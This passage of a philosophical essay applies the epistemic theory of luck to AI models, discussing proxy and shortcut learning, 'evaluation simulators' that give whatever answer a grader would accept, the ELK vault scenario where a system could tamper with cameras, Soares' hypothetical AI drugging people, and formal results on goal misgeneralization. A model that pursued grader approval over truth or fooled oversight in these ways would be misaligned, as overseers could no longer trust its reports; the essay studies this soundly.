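The age difference raises a separate problem, because a theory built on intuitions needs a reason to prefer one age group's intuitions over another's. Researchers also disagree about how much intuitions vary in general. Early experiments appeared to show that people's judgments about philosophical cases depend on their background and on the situation in which they answer. Knobe (2021) argues that these judgments are surprisingly stable across both, but Stich and Machery have challenged his account of the demographic evidence.

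Turri, Buckwalter and Blouw (2015), in *Knowledge and Luck*, studied how luck affects the attribution of knowledge beyond barn cases. Many laboratories in different cultures later collaborated on a replication, *Registered Replication Report* (2024), which used several stories in which a person has good reasons but is right only by luck. The size of the effect varied between stories. It was smallest for the story from the 2015 study, where it was about as small as it had been originally. *Registered Replication Report* suggests that people's verdicts may also depend on things unrelated to knowledge, such as what the protagonist is like.

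That variation is a reason not to read too much into any single story, including Henry's. Stories about a barn, a twin and a clock differ in many ways besides the kind of luck they contain. A better test of whether people treat intervening and environmental luck differently would use pairs of stories that match in everything except the kind of luck, as Pritchard's two stories about the archer and the dog nearly do.

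### The honest shopkeeper

In ethics, the standard example of an accidental success comes from Immanuel Kant. A shopkeeper charges everyone a fair price because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Few people would give him moral credit for doing the right thing. Philosophers say that his action lacks moral worth, meaning that its rightness does not reflect well on him. Most of them accept that an action has moral worth only if it is not right by accident, but they disagree about what makes an action right by accident.

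Kant's explanation sounds like a point about safety. He says that when an action done from a motive other than duty agrees with morality, the agreement is "only very contingent and precarious", because such motives will often lead to wrong actions too. Barbara Herman developed this argument in 1981, and *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident* (Isserow 2018) retells her example with small changes. Someone sees an artist struggling with a painting outside a museum and helps out of simple kindness. The help is right, but the same kindness would have led the helper to assist a thief struggling with a stolen painting. Herman concludes that the helper acted rightly by luck. She thinks the success of a person who acts from duty is no accident, because that person cares whether the action is right.

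Isserow reports an objection from Thomas Hurka that even a desire to do one's duty does not guarantee right action. A dutiful person can be wrong about what duty requires, and may help a thief because he thinks he ought to. Sliwa answers that the person must also know that the action is right. Because knowledge is safe, someone who knows this could not easily have been mistaken. But Isserow thinks this requirement is too demanding. She imagines John, who sees a child drowning and is unsure whether he may risk his own life. He judges it slightly more likely than not that he ought to save her, so he jumps in and saves her. John does not know that he is acting rightly, but it would be harsh to deny him credit.

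In *Moral Worth, Credit, and Non-Accidentality*, Singh rejects the appeal to safety altogether. If self-interest led the shopkeeper to charge fair prices with extreme reliability, he would deserve no more credit than before, because he would still be charging them for the money. His motive would still lack a connection to what makes the action right, and in Singh's view this connection does not consist in what would happen in other possible situations. Temp's case is parallel, since it also involved safety without ability.

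Singh's example of Dora comes closer to Gettier's cases. Dora goes to a concert because misleading evidence has led her to believe, falsely, that the proceeds will go to charity. Going is still the right thing to do, because she promised a friend she would attend, though she has forgotten the promise. She deserves some credit for her good motive, but none for keeping her promise. Singh compares her action to a belief in a Gettier case, where the person reasons well but cannot take credit for the belief being true.

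It can also be a coincidence that a motive matches what makes an action right. Singh imagines Anna, who has to choose between telling a friend a painful truth and sparing her feelings. Anna cares deeply about truthfulness and not at all about her friend's feelings, so she tells the truth. This was the right choice on balance, but she never weighed her friend's feelings, so it was a coincidence that the one thing she cares about mattered more. Singh therefore requires that a person act on sufficient moral reasons because they take those reasons to be sufficient. The motive to "do what is right" would not be enough, since someone with a badly mistaken idea of rightness can have that motive and act rightly by chance.

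### Luck in the motive and luck in the circumstances

Isserow agrees with Singh that robustness is not what matters, and she explains why it can seem to matter. On her account, only a person's actual motive counts, but what they would have done in other circumstances is evidence of that motive. Suppose that someone dives into dangerous rapids to save their poodle. If they would not have jumped in for a Great Dane, because it would have been too heavy, that takes nothing away from the rescue. If they would not have jumped in without an audience, that does take something away, but only because it reveals that they were after applause all along.

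She proposes that a right action is non-accidental if the person acts from a morally relevant concern for its own sake and brings the action about competently. Competence requires a justified belief about what one is doing. This rules out Cara, who wants to do her duty but tosses a coin to decide whether to give to famine relief because she has no idea whether she ought to. Competence does not require that the person would have acted rightly in similar situations.

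Howard (2021), in *One Desire Too Many*, still considers other possible situations but does not hold the person's behaviour fixed across them. He calls it "sufficiency luck" when a person's reasons were strong enough to make the action right but could easily not have been. Sliwa had treated this as a threat to moral worth. Howard compares it to a brilliant free kick that would have missed if the ball had been a centimetre to the left and the player had moved in exactly the same way. Nobody thinks less of the goal, because a good player would have adjusted to the ball. Similarly, someone who drives a friend to an important meeting may deserve credit even if a neighbour's emergency could easily have made it wrong to go, as long as they would have noticed the emergency and responded to it.

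Howard's comparison bears on the difference between luck in the agent and luck in the surroundings. A change in the surroundings counts against the agent only if the agent would have carried on regardless. The shopkeeper would have carried on pursuing profit. If short-changing his customers had become more profitable, he would have used his skill to do that, and his motives would not have been sensitive to the moral reasons, which on balance still favoured honesty.

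Lorentzon's master's thesis, *Moral Worth, Moral Awareness, and Virtuous Motives* (2021), distinguishes most explicitly between accidents in the background conditions, which do not count for or against a person, and accidents in how the person is disposed to feel and think, which can. In one example, a lightning strike frees Harold, a perfect moral agent who is paralysed, to move for a single day, during which he acts rightly. Lorentzon thinks the accident that let Harold act does not lessen his credit. In another, Bob gives a stranger directions to save them time, which is the right thing to do. But saving strangers time is Bob's strongest motive in every situation, even when something far more important is at stake, so Lorentzon considers it a coincidence that his motive and morality agree on this occasion.

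The difference between Bob's luck and Harold's matches the difference between harmful and harmless luck in the theory of knowledge. The lightning gave Harold an opportunity without affecting how he used it, just as chance put the eavesdropper within earshot. Lorentzon's division differs from Pritchard's, however. Pritchard's two kinds of harmful luck arise either between an ability and its success or in the surrounding environment, whereas Bob's problem is his motive. Singh, Isserow and Howard also ask how the motive relates to what makes the action right, and they do not sort their cases into intervening and environmental luck.

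Placing the shopkeeper in Pritchard's scheme therefore requires deciding which ability is supposed to explain his success, and none of them settles this. If it is his skill at running a profitable shop, that skill does produce the fair price and nothing intervenes, but cheating might easily have paid. His case then looks like environmental luck. If it is an ability to recognise and respond to fairness, he did not use it, so the fair price does not come from the relevant ability at all. Dora is easier to place, because the kindness that took her to the concert is unrelated to the promise that made going right.

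### Credit and reliability

A customer who wants the right change would learn more from knowing whether cheating is ever profitable in this shop, and whether the shopkeeper would notice if it were, than from a verdict on the shopkeeper's moral worth. A kind but careless shopkeeper may deserve more credit yet give the wrong change more often. Isserow deliberately allows for such cases. She thinks parents can deserve praise for great sacrifices for their children even if the same devotion would lead them to treat other people's children unfairly. This kind of credit is for one past action, and predicting the next action requires other information.

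The same is true of knowledge. Pritchard says Henry lacks it, Sosa grants him one kind of it, and Murata says he has it. None of them disputes that he would be wrong about the next building if it were a façade. His reliability as a guide to the district depends on how many façades there are and how often he will pass one, and their disagreement does not affect either.

Intuitive verdicts can mislead someone who uses them to judge reliability. As Turri and colleagues note, philosophers commonly hold that knowing something entitles a person to act on it and pass it on to others, while not knowing calls for caution. By that rule, lay people who say the barn-spotter knows, however many fakes surround him, would go on trusting him as the number of fakes grew. Their verdict may still be a good answer to the question of how he came to be right this time.

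Intuitions about cases are more useful for finding out which facts to look for. Asking about the poodle and the audience reveals a motive that the rescue alone would have hidden, because it describes a situation in which concern for the dog and a desire for applause lead to different actions. No intuition can settle whether the rescuer would in fact stay on the bank when nobody is watching, and someone would have to observe that.

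## Applying the two kinds of luck to a model's good behaviour

Pritchard's distinction is about true beliefs, whereas a proxy affects what a model does. Applying the distinction to a model's behaviour takes four substitutions, one for each part of his account. Philosophers and computer scientists have done some related work, but neither the substitutions nor the resulting four-way classification comes from a published source.

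### From true beliefs to fitting behaviour

When we apply the two kinds of luck to a model, its behaviour takes the place of a person's belief. Pritchard's archer example shows that an action can succeed by either kind of luck. Carter and Pritchard argue in *Knowledge-How and Epistemic Luck* that knowing how to do something can survive environmental luck, which rules out knowing that something is true. If they are right, unfriendly surroundings can make a model's successes fragile without making the model less skilled.

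For a model's behaviour, fit with the intended goal takes the place of truth. Unlike truth, this fit depends on what people wanted, which they can easily reinterpret. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that an intention can be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome that the user would have endorsed. It argues for assessing alignment against a target fixed in advance, not one reconstructed from how things turned out. Luck should be assessed against a fixed target too, since developers who could redescribe their aims afterwards could reclassify any lucky success as a sound one.

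The proxy, or whatever else inside the model selects its behaviour, corresponds to the basis of a belief. This part of the analogy is looser because the farmer has mistaken a dog for a sheep and Henry would mistake a façade for a barn, but a model with a proxy need not be mistaken about anything. It may represent its situation correctly and still act in an unintended way because it is pursuing the proxy.

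Finally, the situations that the model may well meet take the place of close possible worlds. Pritchard's two conditions on knowledge, ability and safety, then become two questions about behaviour. The ability question is whether the behaviour responds to what the intended goal is about. One way to test this is to change only what the goal is about. The safety question is whether the behaviour would still fit the intended goal in the situations that the model may well meet.

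| | It would still fit in close situations | It could easily have failed to fit |
|---|---|---|
| **The behaviour responds to what the goal is about** | Sound behaviour | Environmental luck |
| **The behaviour does not respond to it** | Arranged success | Intervening luck |

"Intervening" is the least exact of these labels. The farmer's good eyesight would normally have led him to the truth, but the dog broke that link. If a model's behaviour never responded to the right thing, there was no link to break. The model's case still belongs with the farmer's, because its behaviour is right thanks to something it did not respond to.

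### Three models with the same score

In an invented example, developers decide before training begins that they want true answers. They train three models on 1,000 questions with four options each, and a human grader marks the answers. All three models score 1,000 out of 1,000. Guessing would achieve that with a probability of $4^{-1000}$, so each model must have learned some rule that fits the record, but the record does not show which one.

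Model A picks the longest option. This always works because whoever compiled the questions wrote out the correct options in detail and kept the wrong ones short. Model B picks the option that the grader would accept, and the grader was right about all 1,000 questions. Model B is an evaluation simulator, the kind of model that the formal results in the next section cover. Model C picks the option it believes, meaning the one favoured by its stored information about the subject, and its beliefs are true.

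Changing a question while keeping its four options shows how A differs from B and C. Suppose "Which is the largest planet?" becomes "Which is the smallest planet?" A gives the same answer to both, since it never needs to read the question. B and C change their answers. B does so because it has to work out a lot about planets to predict what a competent grader would accept.

In deployment, other people write the questions, and an option's length is no longer related to whether it is true or whether the grader would accept it. The available evidence is misleading on 10% of the new questions at first, and on 40% later as the subject matter gets harder. On these questions, the grader would accept a false option.

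| Model | True answers in training | True answers when the grader errs on 10% | True answers when the grader errs on 40% | Marks from the same grader at 10% and at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 25% | 25% | 25% and 25% |
| B | 100% | 90% | 60% | 100% and 100% |
| C | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% and 60% |

A's answers in training were true by intervening luck, B's were true by environmental luck, and C's behaviour was sound, provided that the deployment questions were already close. The grader's marks differ greatly from the true scores. Developers who kept relying on the same grader would catch A at once but never catch B. They would also see C fall behind B, and training C further on those marks would push it towards B's rule.

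A drop in the true score would not show which kind of luck was involved. If length became uninformative on only a fifth of the questions, A would score 85%, the same as B would score if the grader erred on 15%.

The remedies do differ. To correct A, the developers have to change the training questions so that length no longer coincides with truth. If length is uninformative on a share $u$ of the questions, A's rule has an expected score of $1-\tfrac{3}{4}u$. Evening out the lengths on every question lowers that score to 25%, but doing so on only 2% of them leaves it at 98.5%, which may not be low enough to displace the rule. The original grader can mark all of these questions.

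None of this would affect B, whose rule earns full marks on every question this grader assesses. To change B's rule, the developers would have to add misleading cases, which the grader would get wrong, and mark them from a better source, such as a measurement or a later outcome. Failing that, they could restrict deployment to questions that the grader judges well. B would still be useful there, because it works out answers. Restricting A to questions by the original compiler would also keep its answers true, but A would not be useful, because people can find the longest option without a model.

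Real networks have learned rules much like A's. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but it did no better than guessing once position no longer depended on shape, because it had learned to use position. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, since the moons were smaller, and no test on pictures of that kind could have shown whether the network was using shape, position or pixel count.

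*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes a plausible way for B to arise. If supervisors sometimes reward a model because of their own false beliefs, it may learn the goal of being as convincing as possible, since that earns more reward than telling the truth. In that scenario the misleading cases already occur in training, where B would outscore C.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

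The nearest published argument is about people who rely on a model's outputs. In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh (2023) considers a hospital that trains a model to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The images of healthy patients come from one public collection and those of Covid patients from another. The collections happen to differ in how much space there is above the patients' shoulders, and the model learns to use this difference. It scores very well in testing and may do reasonably well in practice, but relying on it seems inappropriate.

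Vandenburgh argues that a model deserves trust only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. He thinks the common standard, that people may trust a model if it is right often enough, is too weak. If only 2% of patients have a disease, a model that almost never detects it will be right nearly all the time, even if its outputs have little to do with who is ill. He compares this with a legal puzzle about a bus crash. One company runs 80% of the buses in a city, so blaming it for the crash is probably correct, but the percentage has no direct bearing on whose bus was involved.

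Vandenburgh sees a resemblance between the X-ray model and the stopped clock. But reading clocks is a good method, and the walker is unlucky to meet a broken one, whereas the X-ray model's method itself depends on luck. The same is true of model A, so proxies should not simply be equated with Gettier's cases. Vandenburgh's vocabulary can mislead, though, because he places the walker's luck in the environment. Pritchard would class it as intervening, since the walker's ability does not explain why he is right.

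Vandenburgh tests for such luck with the safety condition. DeGrave and colleagues, whose experiment inspired his example, made artificial images that combined healthy lungs with the backgrounds from Covid patients' images, and the model did worse on them. Its correct diagnoses were therefore unsafe, because a healthy patient could easily have produced an image with the same background.

Using an irrelevant feature is not enough to make a success unsafe, however. Vandenburgh imagines a model that has to report whether $x$ is 0 or 1 and also receives an irrelevant $y$, which is 0 or 1 too. It computes

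$$z = x + 0.3xy$$

and reports 1 whenever $z$ is greater than 0.5. If $x$ is 0, $z$ is 0. If $x$ is 1, $z$ is 1 or 1.3, depending on $y$. The irrelevant variable affects the calculation but never the answer. A researcher who found traces of $y$ inside this model could wrongly conclude that its success was lucky.

Vandenburgh's other main case involves a detector that reliably separates Covid patients from healthy ones but mistakes SARS, a related disease, for Covid. Its diagnoses are safe where SARS is very rare, but in a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct Covid diagnoses are unsafe, because the patient could easily have had SARS. He compares the SARS patients to Goldman's façades. The detector responds to signs of illness, so its correct diagnoses in that hospital fit environmental luck, whereas a correct diagnosis that rests on shoulder space fits intervening luck. Vandenburgh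 explains both cases by a lack of safety and does not sort them into kinds of luck.

In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) applies Pritchard's work on luck directly to language models, though without separating the two kinds. He asked a model to speed up computer programs and explain its choices. Its changes succeeded about 72% of the time, but only 41% of its explanations matched what had happened. For one program, the model recommended processing several numbers at once to reduce slow memory accesses. The program got faster, but not for that reason, and Chacón Sartori calls the success lucky.

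That conclusion goes further than the evidence. He himself suggests that the model learned sound rules of thumb in training but failed to describe them in its explanations. If so, its recommendations may respond to the right features of the program. A craftsman who uses a good technique but explains it badly has not succeeded by luck. Whether the model succeeded through ability depends on what produced its behaviour, and its explanation is only one piece of evidence about that.

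Accuracy can also be misleading evidence. *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (Kearney and Pilarski, 2019) compares two learned predictions of the elbow angle of a robotic arm under human control. Each was supposed to estimate a weighted sum of the angle over roughly the next 2.5 seconds, with later moments counting for less. The first only followed the current angle, so it was not predicting anything. The second rose and fell before the angle did. The first had the lower error, both from moment to moment and over the whole trial, so someone judging by accuracy alone would have preferred it.

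### Which situations are close

Kearney and Pilarski also restate Goldman's barn case as a problem about predictions. A predictor that outputs random numbers may be exactly right at one moment, but that is no evidence of how accurate it will be at others. Its developers have to judge it over a range of situations, and they can't test it in all of them. Kearney and Pilarski argue that nothing in the world makes one set of situations the right one to use. Their random predictor is more like a lucky guesser than like Henry, who does recognise barns, but the problem of choosing the situations applies to both.

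If a model has a planned use, that use gives at least a reason for choosing which situations matter, namely those the model may well meet in it. Vandenburgh shows why developers cannot judge how close a situation is simply by comparing the data. A patient could easily have stood a few centimetres to one side, yet nearly every pixel of the X-ray may change as a result. If a hacker replaces a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a Covid patient's, no pixel differs from the Covid patient's image, but the world would have to be very different for this to happen.

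A training set without misleading questions resembles a county without façades, where most epistemologists grant that Henry knows that he sees a barn. Façades in a distant country would hardly change that. Similarly, a model's failure in other situations makes its present success lucky only if those situations are close to the present one. No model could meet a stricter standard. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, stresses that no learning method can withstand every possible shift, and that researchers have to state and test assumptions about which shifts will occur. Vandenburgh makes the same point about deliberate deception. Researchers have changed a network's verdict by altering a single pixel. People would also fail to recognise a mule painted as a zebra, but this possibility does not stop visitors at an ordinary zoo from knowing that they are looking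 at zebras. Deception of a model likewise matters only if someone is likely to attempt it where the model is used.

Whether B's answers were already lucky during training thus depends on how the developers got their questions. Suppose they drew them at random from a pool in which the grader would err on one question in ten. The chance of drawing 1,000 questions with no misleading ones would be $0.9^{1000}$, or about 1 in $10^{46}$. A clean random sample therefore means that misleading questions are rare in the pool, in which case B's answers become lucky only once B might get questions from elsewhere. However, the developers could not confirm from the marks that the sample was clean, because the grader would not notice the errors.

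Vandenburgh suggests treating a possibility as close when its probability, given the model's output, exceeds some threshold. Suppose a detector flags 100 Covid patients and 1 SARS patient as having Covid. The chance that a flagged patient has SARS is about 1%. If it flags 50 SARS patients instead of 1, the chance is a third. The proposal is easy to apply, but it conflicts with Pritchard's treatment of Lottie, because a threshold would count her belief about her lottery ticket as safe and Pritchard counts it as unsafe.

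How much a model is used also matters. A situation that arises once in 100,000 questions is remote from any single answer by Vandenburgh's measure, but it will arise about ten times a day if the model answers a million questions daily. Developers who ask whether "the model" could easily fail have to say whether they mean one answer or the whole deployment.

### Coincidences that someone has arranged

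In the invented example, A depended on a compiler's habit. If instead a publisher's style guide required the correct option to be the longest, and A only ever saw this publisher's questions, its answers could not easily be false, even though A would still choose them without drawing on the subject matter. They would be arranged successes, like Temp's readings of his broken thermometer. If the publisher might soon drop the rule, the same answers would be true by intervening luck. A coincidence built into every training case is therefore harmless as long as the arrangement is secure.

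An arrangement can also protect a success that does come from ability. Paulson discusses an example by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey in which Janice drives into a community full of barn façades and sees its one real barn. The community has a strict policy of placing its real barn at the southern end of its land, where traffic enters. Janice used to live on that spot and, out of nostalgia, would always have looked there. Her belief is safe, yet Lackey and Paulson both think it is true by luck. Paulson thinks the policy and Janice's nostalgia make her success robust without making her reasons any better.

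Janice recognises a real barn and could hardly have gone wrong, so the table above would class her success as sound. Pritchard's stricter definition also requires her ability to be the reason her success is *safe*. B's success is similarly arranged when its developers restrict it to questions that the grader judges well. B works out the answers, but it cannot easily go wrong only as long as the restriction keeps misleading questions away. The sound cell should be reserved for behaviour that would go on fitting because of what the model responds to.

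### How to describe what a model did

Each of these verdicts depends on how the model's rule is described. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman imagine someone who sees a maple tree through a window and believes it is a maple. The process that produced this belief can be described as sight, which is fairly reliable, or as identifying a maple by the characteristic look of its leaves, which is more reliable still. It can also be described as perceiving a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is generally unreliable, although the window is transparent. The same process fits endlessly many other descriptions.

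B's behaviour can also be described in different ways. "It gives the answer that a competent grader would accept on an easy question" describes a safe way of answering, but "It gives the answer that this grader would accept" does not. An even narrower description, which fixes the question and the four options, removes the luck from A's answers too, because the largest planet could not easily have been a different one. The farmer's belief, by contrast, stays lucky even on a narrow description. As with the broken calculator, it is more useful to ask which other answers the same rule could easily have produced.

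One proposed way to identify the rule suits machines well. *Algorithm and parameters* (Lyons 2019) sorts ways of forming beliefs by the detailed procedure that turns inputs into outputs, together with certain variables that affect how the procedure runs. A trained model is such a procedure, but the whole network is a very long one, and it may use different shortcuts on different inputs. A and C gave the same 1,000 outputs in training, so the developers could not have told from outputs alone which procedure they had. By Lyons's criterion, knowing the procedure would settle the matter, but someone would still have to find out what it is.

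The answer to the ability question also depends on what the developers want. If they want true answers, the relevant ability is working out what is true, and B uses it. If they want honesty, in the sense that the model reports its own beliefs, B does this only by coincidence, and its success moves to the intervening cell. The shopkeeper's case raised the same kind of choice. Even C fits only the second aim perfectly. It would be honest in any surroundings, but it would give false answers if it had absorbed a popular misconception.

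Luck can also occur in training, before a model answers anything. Suppose nineteen out of twenty training runs, each starting from different random values, would have produced B, but the developers' one run produced C. The developers were lucky to get C, though nothing about its answers is lucky. Carter and Pritchard discuss a comparable case from Jason Stanley. A trainee pilot learns from a malicious impostor on a simulator with randomised controls, and by chance both the advice and the simulator's responses are exactly right. Stanley denies that the trainee knows how to fly. Ted Poston replies that the trainee would handle a plane as well as anyone who had taken a normal course.

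Poston's view applies more easily to a model, because a trained network with fixed parameters behaves the same however it came about. Luck in its training is therefore harmless, like the luck of the walker who narrowly avoided being blinded by a branch. The developers still should not expect another run to go as well, and whether they were lucky to trust C is a separate question.

### Two failures under one name

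In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, Nate Soares complains that researchers use one term for failures that need different solutions. He describes two AI systems that tell people jokes, buy them flowers and listen to their troubles during training. The first pursues a concept of happiness that differs from the developers' concept in extreme cases. Once it is powerful enough, it locks people in separate cells and fills them with opiates. The second pursues a mixture of goals other than happiness, such as acquiring energy and memory, which happen to balance out as kindness in training. Once it is more capable, it spends most resources on those goals.

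Soares thinks correcting the first system means making its concept match the intended one even in extreme cases, while correcting the second means getting it to care about one particular concept at all. He thinks "misgeneralization" describes the second especially badly, because primates that invented contraception had never been pursuing a concept of reproductive fitness and so were not extending one incorrectly. He also warns against expecting smarter systems to solve the problem by understanding what people mean by "happiness", because a system can understand a goal without pursuing it. B is a modest example, since it may believe the true answer and still give the one the grader would accept.

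The replies to Soares dispute both his complaint about the term and his division between the two systems. Steven Byrnes defends the term as a neutral description. He argues that a model receives feedback in some situations and acts in others, and "mis" means only that its later actions were wrong by the programmer's standard. Another commenter, who helped write Langosco and colleagues' definition, would call the first system a case of misspecification, because a reward for making people happy might score the opiates highly. A third commenter sees only a difference of degree, since both systems have a wrong goal and one goal is just tidier than the other.

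Soares does not discuss luck, but his systems fall into different cells. The first responds to how people feel and fails in situations where its concept differs from the developers', as B does when the grader errs. The second responds to energy and memory, and people's happiness is a by-product, much as true answers are a by-product of A's preference for length. This reading somewhat weakens the third commenter's objection. The tidiness of a system's goals may well be a matter of degree, but we can still ask whether its good behaviour in training depended on people's feelings. The answer affects where developers should look for failures. The first system would fail in unusual ways of making people feel good, and the second would fail wherever kindness stops bringing it energy and memory.

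### The objection that this is all distribution shift

A machine-learning researcher may reply that both kinds of luck are familiar cases of a model doing well on one distribution and badly on another, for which theorists already have tools. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) develop this position most fully in *Alignment via Generalization*. They propose to express the developers' intention through many specific requirements, each with its own examples, loss measure and limit on acceptable loss. They call each requirement a "proxy", which is yet another use of the word. Alignment then becomes a question of whether success on the requirements used in training extends to the others.

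For a model $h$, they write $R(h;\mathcal{T})$ for the average squared amount by which its losses exceed the limits across the whole population of requirements $\mathcal{T}$, and $R(h;\mathcal{T}_{\rm tr})$ for the same average across the training requirements. The misalignment gap is

$$G(h) = R(h;\mathcal{T}) - R(h;\mathcal{T}_{\rm tr}).$$

They also prove how much testing some guarantees require. For instance, if losses lie between 0 and 1, a tester could draw 120 new requirements at random, check the model on 35 new examples of each, and accept it only if it passes all 120 checks. A model that exceeded the limit by more than 0.1 on over 5% of requirements would have at most a 5% chance of passing. The tester needs no theory about why the model succeeds, and the test treats A and B alike.

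The objection is correct about prediction. Anyone who knows a model's rule and the questions it will be asked can calculate its score, as the example did, without knowing which kind of luck is involved.

*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) also separates several causes of distribution shift. In selection bias, the inputs $X$ change while the correct label for each input stays the same, so $P(Y \mid X)$ does not change. For example, a network trained on photographs might have to recognise chairs in paintings. In a spurious correlation, the relation between some feature of the input and the label changes. If nearly all the waterbirds in training appear against water, a network may learn to recognise the water and then fail on a duck in a field.

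Selection bias and spurious correlation don't distinguish B from A, because both descriptions fit both models. The true answer to a given question never changes, so both models face selection bias. Both also rely on a cue that becomes less informative. The probability that the longest option is true falls from 1 to 0.25, and the probability that the grader's choice is true falls from 1 to 0.9 and then 0.6. Liu and colleagues say that spurious correlations generally arise from one form of selection bias. Their categories describe how the data changed, so we can't use them to tell whether the model's earlier success came from the relevant ability.

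That matters when choosing tests. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua state that all their guarantees are relative to the chosen collection of requirements, and that a large collection helps only as far as it captures the relevant ones. Almost any varied collection of questions would expose A, because the lengths of the options would vary too. But B could pass every requirement in a large collection if the same grader supplied all the marks. Its measured gap would then be zero even though 40% of its answers were false. To detect the problem, a developer would first have to suspect that B's success depended on the grader being right, and then add questions whose answers came from another source.

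## Formal results on goals that training cannot tell apart

If a grader marks every training answer correctly, the marks cannot show whether a model aims at the truth or at the grader's approval. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described this difficulty informally before others proved theorems about it. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out the sequence whose footage people would rate best. A clever enough plan could replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera, and still produce perfect footage. To predict that footage, the system would have to represent the tampering somehow, so its developers would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

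They could train a "reporter", an extra part of the network that answers questions, on simple cases where people are sure of the answer. Two kinds of reporter could do well on these. A direct translator puts what the system represents about the vault into human terms, while a human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage. If people never mislabel cases, the two fit the labels equally well, and Christiano and colleagues say it is "not obvious which one gradient descent", the usual training algorithm, "would find". If people sometimes mislabel cases, the human simulator fits the labels better because it copies the mistakes.

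### Distributions, agents and goals

Friedl, Ward and colleagues make both points precise in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* using causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each diagram has variables for the environment, the agent's decision, and the utility, which is the score that training tries to raise. Arrows into the decision show what the agent observes. In one example, a model answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine influences these measurements, but neither the model nor its developers observe it. The score therefore cannot depend directly on sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the score.

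A distribution shift changes how one or more variables get their values. For example, the average temperature might rise from 10°C to 20°C because the reports now come from a hotter country. Let $I$ be the set of all distributions that such changes could produce, and let $S$ be the set of training distributions, which is usually much smaller.

A policy specifies what to do given each observation. An agent $\Gamma$ is a rule that assigns a policy $\Gamma(\sigma)$ to every distribution $\sigma$ in $I$. It is *robustly capable* if each $\Gamma(\sigma)$ is optimal, meaning no other policy has a higher expected utility under $\sigma$. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows no wind. A robustly capable agent whose score depends on the real weather would stop repeating the reading and estimate the wind from the other measurements. The definition is idealised because $\Gamma$ receives the distribution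 as an input, whereas a real network would have to detect the jammed gauge itself.

Goal-environment ambiguity now has an exact definition. A training environment is ambiguous between the training goal $U$ and another goal $\tilde U$ if, for every $\sigma$ in $S$, the two goals have the same set of optimal policies. The goal $\tilde U$ *substantially diverges* from $U$ if there is some distribution in $I$ where every policy that is optimal for $\tilde U$ does very badly by the standard of $U$. An agent misgeneralizes its goal on new distributions if it meets two conditions:

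- On the training distributions, it is robustly capable at $U$.
- On the new distributions, it is robustly capable at some other goal $\tilde U$, but its policies fall far short of the best available for $U$.

### Why shared optimal policies are enough

Lemma 1 applies to a training strategy that may output any agent robustly capable at $U$ on $S$. If the environment is ambiguous between $U$ and a substantially divergent $\tilde U$, such a strategy may output an agent that misgeneralizes its goal.

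To prove this, Friedl and colleagues construct an agent that pursues $\tilde U$ perfectly in every distribution. Its policies on $S$ are optimal for $\tilde U$, and because of the ambiguity they are also optimal for $U$. The agent is therefore robustly capable at $U$ on $S$, so the strategy may output it. But $\tilde U$ substantially diverges from $U$, so in some distribution outside $S$ the agent does very badly at $U$.

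More training examples from the same distributions would not help distinguish the two goals, since both lead to the same behaviour on all of them.

### Graders who make predictable mistakes

To apply the lemma to questions and answers, Friedl and colleagues add an evaluator, which can be a person or an automatic check. The evaluator makes its best guess at the truth and gives 1 point to an answer that matches the guess and 0 to any other. An evaluation simulator always gives the answer that matches the evaluator's guess. An honest agent gives the answer it considers most probable, and a truthful agent gives the true one. A football referee who trusts linesmen with a 99% success rate is honest but not truthful when they mislead him. Friedl and colleagues prove that for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information, honest answers and true answers are the same. Rewarding true answers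 therefore looks like a promising way to train honesty.

It fails if the evaluator makes *learnable mistakes* in training. These occur when, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. Suppose 90% of programs of a certain kind contain a bug, but a human reviewer passes 80% of programs of that kind as correct. The honest answer, "buggy", earns 0.2 points on average, and "correct" earns 0.8. According to Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator.

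Random mistakes need not have this effect. If the reviewer could always recognise a bug but reversed one verdict in five at random, they would call these programs buggy 74% of the time, and "buggy" would still be the best answer.

The outcome of training in Theorem 5.1 does not depend on luck, because the wrong answer earns higher marks. By the distinction drawn at the start, this is a flawed reward rather than goal misgeneralization. The theorem also assumes, among other technical conditions, that the agent makes a single decision that affects nothing in its environment except its score, so it does not cover systems whose actions change what they face next.

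Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, try to use a model's tendency to follow its evaluator. They describe the evaluator in each training prompt, then describe an ideal one when the model is in use. In a small experiment, a language model judged whether a user's answers to one-digit additions were correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. After training, when the prompt described an evaluator who could not be swayed, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions.

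The improvement was uneven because the model did not learn to use the descriptions in three of the nine training runs. Half the range of rewards already favoured rejecting wrong answers, so the model did not have to infer honesty from dishonest evaluators alone. Even if the method works, the model may still be an evaluation simulator that simulates a better evaluator.

### Graders who are right throughout training

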